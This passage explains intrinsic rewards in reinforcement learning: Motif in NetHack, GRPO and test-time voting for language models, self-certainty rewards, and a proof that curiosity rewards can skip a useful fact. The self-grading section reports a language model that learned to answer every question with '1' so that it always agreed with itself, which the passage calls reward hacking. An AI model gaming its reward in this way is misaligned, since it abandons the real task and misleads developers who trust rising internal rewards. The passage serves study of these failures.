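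The simplest version of their method stored the labels in a table and gave a reward of 1 for every message labelled helpful. This worked surprisingly well because early NetHack often repeats the same messages. A small network that learned to predict the labels did slightly better. It matched Motif on every task except "oracle", without using any messages from agents trained on the score. When the researchers discarded 99 per cent of the labels, the table version did much worse, but the network was hardly affected.

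Zheng and colleagues also tried a much cruder reward, based on how closely a message's words resembled the goal's. It came close to Motif on the same tasks, so simple hints may account for much of the benefit in the early game. But it couldn't distinguish "collect gold but don't kill monsters" from the reverse, because both goals use almost the same words. Two agents trained on these goals with the crude reward behaved almost identically, while labels from Llama 3.1 produced one agent that favoured gold and another that favoured combat. The crude reward also depended on dividing by $N^3$. Without that division, the agent never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested.

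A single reward is still a poor guide to a task with several stages. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, therefore described five skills, such as exploring a level, finding the stairs down and trading with shopkeepers. They trained each skill on its own Motif reward and had a language model write the code that switches between them. The table shows how often agents reached three places in the game:

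| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for this task | Agent trained on the task's reward and the game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi, the Oracle's home | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif needed only new switching code for these tasks, with no further training. The skills had to train in the same episodes, because an agent can't practise trading until it can explore well enough to find a shop. When each skill trained in separate episodes, most never learned to earn their own reward. The method still needs people who know the game to decide which skills the agent will need.

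### Comparing answers to the same question

Language models can also be the ones in training. To improve a model's reasoning, developers often give it mathematics questions with known answers and reward it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A popular algorithm for this, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with each other. In the form given in *SelectTTRL* (2026), the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

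$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage takes the place of the return in the policy update, so a positive one makes an answer more likely.

If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which can still change the parameters a little, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.

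This is the zero-reward problem again, but for individual questions. A model that solves a question 1 per cent of the time will get every attempt wrong in 92 per cent of groups of eight and 85 per cent of groups of 16.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system that builds on GRPO, leaves out every question where all or none of the model's answers are correct and samples others to fill the batch. This avoids wasting updates, but the model still learns nothing from the questions it can't solve. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) extends DAPO by giving extra weight to rare correct answers on hard questions, but it too requires at least one correct answer. If there are none, the model has to learn from something else, such as the easier graphs that Prakash and Buvanesh mixed into their training.

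### Letting the model vote

Developers can avoid the zero rewards, and the need for known answers, by letting the model supply the reward. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples many answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Even a question that the model always gets wrong now produces an update, as long as the model's answers differ.

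The method relies on the most common answer being right more often than a single attempt. If a model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and no wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, the correct answer will usually win the vote, and training will make it more common still. But when a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes that answer more common in the same way.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is 42, and a model gives the following eight answers:

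| Answer | Times given | Advantage with voting | Advantage with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 42 (correct) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 40 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With voting, the model learns to give the wrong answer more often, and both correct responses make the correct answer less likely. Suppose for simplicity that the model chooses directly among these three answers, with probabilities equal to their shares of the group. A single update with a step size of 1 then reduces the chance of answering 42 from 25 to 14 per cent. If responses were rewarded for matching the true answer instead, the same update would raise it to 41 per cent.

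In later rounds, 36 wins by a larger margin. Once all eight answers are 36, every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer correct the mistake.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and checks answers with external tools before counting them. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting also discards information, because an answer that narrowly loses gets the same zero reward as one that appeared once. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the winning answer's share of the votes for each question and how often the winner has recently changed, and intervenes when the correct answer seems at risk of disappearing.

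### Rewarding confidence

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents Intuitor, a method that doesn't compare final answers at all. It keeps GRPO but replaces the external reward with the model's *self-certainty*. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

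$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the response and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. $U$ gives every token the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from $U$. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50 and 50 per cent would give a reward of 0, 90 and 10 per cent would give 0.51, and 99 and 1 per cent would give 1.61. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

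Intuitor uses self-certainty as an intrinsic reward, which trains a model to produce text it finds predictable. Curiosity has the opposite effect, leading an agent away from what it can already predict.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove under simplifying assumptions that rewarding self-certainty reduces the policy's entropy, so the model's choices become less varied. They also study a reward equal to the negative of the entropy at each token, which is an entropy bonus with its sign reversed.

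### Early gains, then collapse

Self-grading can work very well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using the majority vote among its 32 answers to each question as the reward. They trained on three sets of questions and tested the model on other competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three training sets, its best accuracy matched that from training with the true answers.

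On the third and hardest set, of about 17,000 questions, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was about 75 per cent of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached. As accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with 1, surrounded by meaningless text. It answered a question about perfect squares with only the word "espionage", a dash and the number 1.

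Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for their reward, since a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. Like the boat in CoastRunners, the model found an easier way to earn reward than doing the task. Once every answer is 1, all advantages are zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the original model can move it back toward that model.

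The same process made training stable on a very small set. Trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, the model soon gave the same answer to a given problem nearly every time. The advantages disappeared and training effectively stopped before the model could learn to ignore the questions. Its majority votes were only slightly more accurate than the original model's, so most of the gain came from giving the majority answer more consistently.

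Rewards for confidence follow a similar pattern, but not in every model. Zhang and colleagues trained several small models and measured their accuracy on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and AIME2025 (a hard competition):

| Model | Reward | Test | Before training | Step 20 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% |
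| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | GSM8K | 64.9% | 77.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Minus entropy | MATH500 | 59.1% | 72.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Minus entropy | AIME2025 | 50.0% | 61.5% | 30.8% |

The model specialised in mathematics kept improving, while the "Instruct" model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, only got worse. Qwen3-4B improved on MATH500 but lost accuracy on the harder competition test, so a developer who watched only MATH500 could have missed the decline.

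Much of the early gain wasn't better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B failed to put its answer in the required format on 67 of the MATH500 problems, and by step 20 this had fallen to 3. If we count correct answers in any format, the number hardly changed, going from 291 to 289, and by step 40 it was down to 261. (The text of the paper gives 235, but according to its own table, this is the number of wrong answers.)

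Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a shift from too little confidence to too much. When they asked Qwen3-1.7B for the remainder of a polynomial division, the untrained model found the correct answer, $-13x+3$, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training to reduce its entropy, the model gave the correct answer directly. After 80 steps, it made a mistake adding the terms and confidently answered $-5x+3$. In a related test, words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" became less common as training on self-certainty continued, although the model needs some of these words to notice errors.

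### Keeping the judge apart from the model

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. The simplest was to stop training at the peak, which they could find with true answers for 1 per cent of the questions. Another was to take all the votes once, from the original model, and use them as fixed labels, so that the model in training couldn't raise its reward by changing the vote. It did about as well as with constantly updated votes, without the instability.

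The last was to train only on the easiest third of the questions. The model became roughly as accurate as one trained with true answers on the full set, and it didn't collapse in three passes through the data. Selecting the questions on which the original model's answers were most consistent also worked, so this method requires no true answers. But the reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and the researchers expect that the model could still collapse with longer training.

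*Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the current model, and adds supervision from a second view of the data. SelectTTRL keeps the voting rule and only changes which questions the model trains on. Each of these methods makes self-agreement harder to exploit, but a consistent mistake can still win the vote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that such failures can go unnoticed because the internal reward keeps rising, and argues that developers need evidence from outside the training loop.

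### Exploration bonuses for language models

If self-grading makes a model's answers too similar, an obvious remedy is to reward unusual ones. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) examines this remedy for models trained on agreement among their own answers. It cites a proposal to use a majority vote to choose which answers to reward and a novelty bonus to keep the model's responses varied.

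A bonus for rare answers can keep the correct answer from disappearing, but it can't show which answer is correct. In the example with eight answers, a small bonus would slow the spread of 36, but 36 would still win the vote. The bonus would also favour 40, which appeared once, over the correct answer, which appeared twice. A bonus large enough to outweigh the vote would give 40 the highest reward.

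If answers can be checked reliably, a bonus could also help by producing an update when every answer is wrong. But GRPO can greatly exaggerate the bonus's effect. Suppose five answers are 36 and three are 40, all of them wrong, and the model gets a bonus of $b/\sqrt{n}$ for an answer that appears $n$ times in the group. GRPO subtracts the mean bonus from each answer's bonus and divides by the standard deviation. Both the difference and the standard deviation are proportional to $b$, so $b$ cancels out unless it is so small that $\epsilon$ matters. The advantage is then +1.29 for 40 and −0.77 for 36, the same as if 40 had been correct.

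A bonus weight that looks negligible next to a reward of 1 therefore has its full effect on questions the model can't solve. On those questions, the bonus pushes the model away from its usual mistake but towards any other answer, including an unlimited number of wrong ones. A designer could avoid this by adding the bonus after the division, so that a small bonus stays small, or by leaving out the division.

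## The alarm machine: a proof that maximising curiosity can miss the useful fact

When a curious agent explores badly, either its reward is at fault or it hasn't learned to maximise that reward. In October 2026, Scott Viteri, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Clark Barrett separated these causes in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by considering agents that maximise their reward perfectly. They describe a machine with an alarm and prove that several well-known curiosity rewards favour an agent that never checks whether the alarm will ring.

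### The choice at startup

The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or it never rings. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes:

- In *inspection* mode, the display shows once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then goes blank.
- In *play* mode, the display stays on but never gives this answer. At each turn it shows a digit that the agent selects with a button, in one of two random colours.

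In both modes, display turns alternate with alarm turns, when the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing. The agent knows from the start that each colour has a 50 per cent chance, so watching the colours teaches it nothing.

An agent in play mode learns about the alarm only if it rings. After a thousand silent turns, the alarm could still ring on the next turn or never ring at all. An agent that inspects misses only the digits and colours, whose behaviour it already knows.

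### Reproducing what another policy would have seen

Under Viteri and colleagues' criterion, one policy explores at least as well as another if its history can be used to reproduce what the other would have seen. An agent that inspected could write a convincing record of a run in play mode by copying the alarm signals, following the other policy's rule for pressing buttons and flipping a coin for each colour. An agent that played couldn't do the same for an inspection, because it would have to guess the answer.

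In symbols, let $Q$ be a *world*, meaning one possible way for the machine to behave, and let $K_{\pi,t}(Q)$ be the probability distribution of the history after $t$ steps of policy $\pi$ in that world. A *decoder* $G$ turns one history into another, possibly with the help of random numbers, but doesn't know which world is the real one. The error in reproducing $n$ steps of another policy $\rho$ is

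$$\delta(K_{\pi,t}, K_{\rho,n}) = \inf_G \sup_Q \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(G K_{\pi,t}(Q),\, K_{\rho,n}(Q)\big).$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula takes the best decoder and tests it in the world where it does worst. Policy $\pi$ explores at least as well as $\rho$ if

$$\inf_t \, \delta(K_{\pi,t}, K_{\rho,n}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } n.$$

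The agent may therefore collect data for any length of time, provided the error can be made as small as we want. If the reverse comparison fails, $\pi$ explores strictly better.

If a later decision has a payoff between 0 and 1, using the reproduced history instead of the real one lowers the best expected payoff by at most the error.

If a policy inspects with probability $s$, its error in reproducing the inspection answer is $(1-s)/2$, however long it waits. An agent in play mode sees the same things in a world where the alarm never rings as in one where it rings after the agent stops collecting data, so its decoder must output "it will ring" equally often in both. If it does so 70 per cent of the time, it is wrong 70 per cent of the time in the first world and 30 per cent in the second. The best it can do is give each answer half the time, for an error of 1/2.

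### Rewards for rare and surprising observations

The machine outputs only four symbols, with the same symbol for a blank display and a silent alarm, so the pseudo-count bonus can use ordinary counts. Viteri and colleagues set the reward for seeing a symbol to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has seen it before.

After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but the blank symbol, and over 1,000 steps it earns at most about 64. An agent in play mode that always selects the second digit keeps seeing it in both colours and earns about 104. In any run of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest expected total skips inspection. If the run never ends, every policy's total is infinite, so the total favours neither mode.

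The prediction-error reward from the example of the television with 30 channels, measured in bits, is the *surprise* $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability that the agent had given to its observation. Suppose the agent initially gives a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm turn, 1/8 to the second, and so on. The table shows the average surprise at each turn, and how much of it is information about the alarm:

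| Turn | Inspect: surprise | Inspect: information | Play: surprise | Play: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First display turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First alarm turn | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Second display turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second alarm turn | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Whole run, discount factor 0.99 | 2.96 | 1.96 | 53.7 | 1.91 |
| Whole run, no discounting | 3 | 2 | infinite | 2 |

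At startup, inspection reveals one useful bit and a random colour, while play reveals a random digit and a random colour. Both earn 2 bits of surprise, so the reward is the same for the useful bit as for the random digit. After that, play earns a full bit for every random colour.

Play also earns more at the first alarm turn. For an agent that has played, the alarm has a 25 per cent chance of ringing, so the average surprise is 0.81 bits. Half the time, an agent that has inspected already knows that the alarm will stay silent. Otherwise, the chance of a ring is 50 per cent, so its average surprise over both cases is 0.5 bits.

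Play earns at least as much surprise at every turn, and more at some, so the best policy skips inspection at every discount factor below one, however patient the agent is.

### Telling noise from ignorance

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, had already proposed an agent that seeks information and doesn't count noise as information. Viteri and colleagues credit them with observing that surprise-seeking agents are attracted to noise. The new proof goes further by identifying every best policy on one machine and calculating what each one misses.

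Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain why surprise mixes up the two. The agent's prediction is an average over possible worlds, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is:

$$q(o) = \sum_Q w_Q \, Q(o).$$

An agent might predict heads with 50 per cent probability because it knows the coin is fair, or because it knows the coin has either two heads or two tails but not which. The toss is equally surprising in both cases, but the agent learns something only in the second. If no possible world contains randomness, all surprise comes from ignorance, so a surprise-seeking agent works well. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents both eventually act optimally in every deterministic computable environment.

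The information columns in the table subtract the surprise that would remain if the agent knew which world it was in. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use the same identity, which in the notation here is

$$I(Q; o) = H(o) - \mathbb{E}_Q\, H(o \mid Q),$$

where $H$ is expected surprise. For a random colour, both terms are 1, so the information is zero.

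### Empowerment, varied states and distinct skills

*Empowerment* measures how much influence an agent can have on what it observes next. It is the largest number of bits that the later observation can carry about the agent's action:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(a; o').$$

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) gives the example of a grid cell from which the agent can move to four neighbouring cells, so the cell's empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. On the alarm machine, the agent can choose between two digits while the display is on, which gives 1 bit at every display turn. A blank display gives 0, and so does the alarm, which the agent can't influence. The policy that maximises empowerment therefore keeps the display working and never inspects, so the agent never learns the one fact it didn't know.

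Viteri and colleagues test the next reward, *state-visitation entropy*, in a separate environment with a starting point and two rooms. This reward is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over many states. One action, the test, always leads to the same room, but the agent doesn't know in advance which one. The other action leads to a random room. After either action, the agent stays in that room forever.

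Taking the test would reveal the unknown fact about the environment. But an agent that takes it always ends up in the same room, while an agent that chooses randomly ends up in each room half the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the entropy is about 1.07 bits for the random action and 0.08 bits for the test. The policy that maximises entropy therefore never takes the test, although in any single run it stays in one room, just as an agent that took the test would.

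A related objective, the *maximum occupancy principle*, rewards variety both in actions and in what follows them. In a similar environment, an agent can read the unknown bit or move randomly to one of two states. The best policy under this objective reads the bit one time in three, because this makes the three possible results equally likely.

*Diversity Is All You Need*, a method for learning skills without a task, gives the agent a random label at the start of each run. The agent earns reward for reaching states that let an observer tell which label it received, and for varying its actions. The test environment has two labels and three possible first actions. One action reads an unknown bit, and the other two lead to separate marked states.

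If the agent sometimes read the bit under both labels, the resulting state wouldn't identify the label. An optimal policy therefore reads the bit under at most one label, and so in at most half of all runs. It can also get the maximum reward without ever reading the bit, by going to one marked state for each label.

### Changes in belief

Another approach rewards the agent for changing its beliefs about which world it is in. Viteri and colleagues compare four ways of measuring the change from old probabilities $q$ to new ones $p$. The information reward is $\sum_Q p(Q)\log_2\frac{p(Q)}{q(Q)}$. The *Brier* reward adds up the squared changes, the *absolute* reward adds up their absolute values, and the *Hellinger* reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

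All four favour inspection on the alarm machine at every discount factor below one. To tell them apart, the researchers use 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. Without discounting, it earns:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 3 |
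| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute reward for learning one bit is always 1, because half the remaining worlds lose a total probability of 1/2 and the other half gain the same amount. Learning everything in one step always earns less than 2, because the false worlds lose less than 1 in total and the true world gains the same amount. Three one-bit steps therefore earn more than one complete answer. The Hellinger reward also favours the incomplete option, and both rewards still do so at any discount factor from 0.9 upwards.

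The information and Brier rewards avoid this because, on average, each equals the increase in a fixed score of the agent's beliefs. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate steps cancel out, so the total depends only on what the agent knows at the start and at the end.

The result for *compression progress*, which rewards the agent for finding a shorter description of its history, is weaker. Here, one of two buttons is useful because it reveals an unknown bit, while the other gives a random bit. Every later observation repeats the first. When we average over the two values of the unknown bit, each policy produces the same distribution of histories whichever button is useful. If the compressor has no information about which button is useful, the score it gives a policy can't depend on that. So whichever button a highest-scoring policy presses first, that button is the wrong one in one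 version of the machine. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens if the compressor has information about which worlds are possible.

### When information gain rewards every improvement

If the agent considers a finite number of worlds and gives each a probability above zero, any strict improvement in exploration raises the expected total of either the information reward or the Brier reward, provided there is no discounting. If some policy can reproduce everything that every other policy would have seen, the policies with the highest expected total are exactly those that can do this.

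The same holds for rewards based on any other continuous score of beliefs that is *strictly convex*, meaning that evidence raises the expected score whenever it might change the agent's beliefs.

A finite number of worlds matters because these rewards measure average uncertainty, while the criterion tests the worst case. If each of 16 worlds has a probability of 1/16, the error in the worst world is at most 16 times the average error, so it goes to zero when the average does. With infinitely many worlds, the probabilities have no positive minimum, so this argument fails. Viteri and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for some infinite collections, but the alarm machine isn't one of them.

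On the alarm machine, every policy eventually gains the same 2 bits of information. After ten silent alarm turns in play mode, the probability that the alarm will still ring has fallen to 1 in 1,025. The average uncertainty goes to zero, even though the worst-case error remains 1/2. Discounting favours inspection, which provides information earlier, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the difference is only about 0.05 bits. A perfect maximiser would detect this difference, but an agent that learns from noisy samples might not.

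The agent therefore loses little by playing if its initial probabilities are right and it can wait, which weakens the example as a criticism. But the pseudo-count, surprise and empowerment rewards would still favour play if the agent couldn't hear the alarm in either mode, and then it would never learn the answer.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any collection of worlds, as long as the numbers of actions and observations are finite:

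$$J_w(\pi) = 1 - \sum_j w_j\, \ell_j(\pi).$$

The sum runs over an infinite list of experiments that the agent could have carried out from the start. The list comes arbitrarily close to every possible experiment. For experiment $j$, $\ell_j$ is the error that remains after unlimited data collection. The weights $w_j$ are positive and add up to 1.

Some environments make complete exploration impossible, even with this score. If the agent's first action can reveal either of two unknown bits, and it never gets a chance to learn the other, the weights determine which bit it chooses.

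### If the agent can start again

An agent that could restart the alarm machine without changing the world could inspect once and play afterwards. Earlier theory on *reward-free exploration* assumes this kind of restart. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores over many episodes without any reward. The agent is then given one or more reward functions and has to find a nearly optimal policy for each from the data it has already collected.

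Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, create a temporary reward of 1 for being there and train policies to collect it. Once the agent arrives, it picks its next action at random.
2. Choose among all these policies at random and record what happens.
3. Use the data to estimate how each action changes the state.
4. When a real reward function arrives, plan with these estimates.

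Some states are almost impossible to reach, whatever the agent does. The algorithm can ignore them because they hardly affect any policy's return.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a permitted loss of $\epsilon$, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$. No algorithm can do better than about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ in general. If the agent knew the reward in advance, about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ would be enough, so preparing for every possible reward adds a factor of $S$.

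Later methods reduced the dependence on $H$. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaces the separate temporary rewards with the single aim of reducing uncertainty in the value of every policy under every reward function. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a further improvement with a bonus of $1/n$ for an action the agent has tried $n$ times in a state, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 tries, the bonus is 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the agent moves on sooner from what it has already tried.

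Jin and colleagues also note that a policy with the highest possible state-visitation entropy covers the states about as well as their own. This is consistent with the example of the two rooms, where the agent visits both rooms over many runs but never takes the test. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues would take the test, because it tries every action in each state it can reach.

Orseau and colleagues' information-seeking agent has a different guarantee. It learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, but only actions starting from its current situation. In the four-bit example, an agent that has chosen to learn three bits can correctly predict that no later action will reveal the fourth. Viteri and colleagues also count the chance to learn the fourth bit that the agent lost at the start.

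### From best policies to working agents

The proofs about the alarm machine concern policies that maximise a reward exactly, so they can't be used to predict what a neural network will do during training. For example, an agent may inspect by accident while it is still learning. Its training data would then contain the answer even if its final policy never inspects.

A designer also cannot switch to a score that always rewards better exploration. Suppose an agent can wait or reveal an unknown bit, and a score gives a higher value to revealing the bit immediately than to waiting forever. For any program, we can write a policy that simulates the program a little further at each step and reveals the bit only if the program stops. If the program ever stops, the policy eventually learns as much as one that reveals the bit immediately, so a score that follows the criterion must give the two policies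 the same value. If the program never stops, the policy is identical to waiting forever.

Calculating the score accurately would therefore tell us whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The score could still be computable for a more limited set of policies.

Viteri and colleagues tried such a limited version on 22 small sets of worlds, using three-step policies. They chose policies that minimised the average error in reproducing other three-step policies, then tested how well the chosen policies reproduced four-step ones. This method beat the Brier reward in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two, but they had designed the comparison after looking at these cases. In an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds and a different measure of success, a similar score tied with the Brier reward five times and lost five times.
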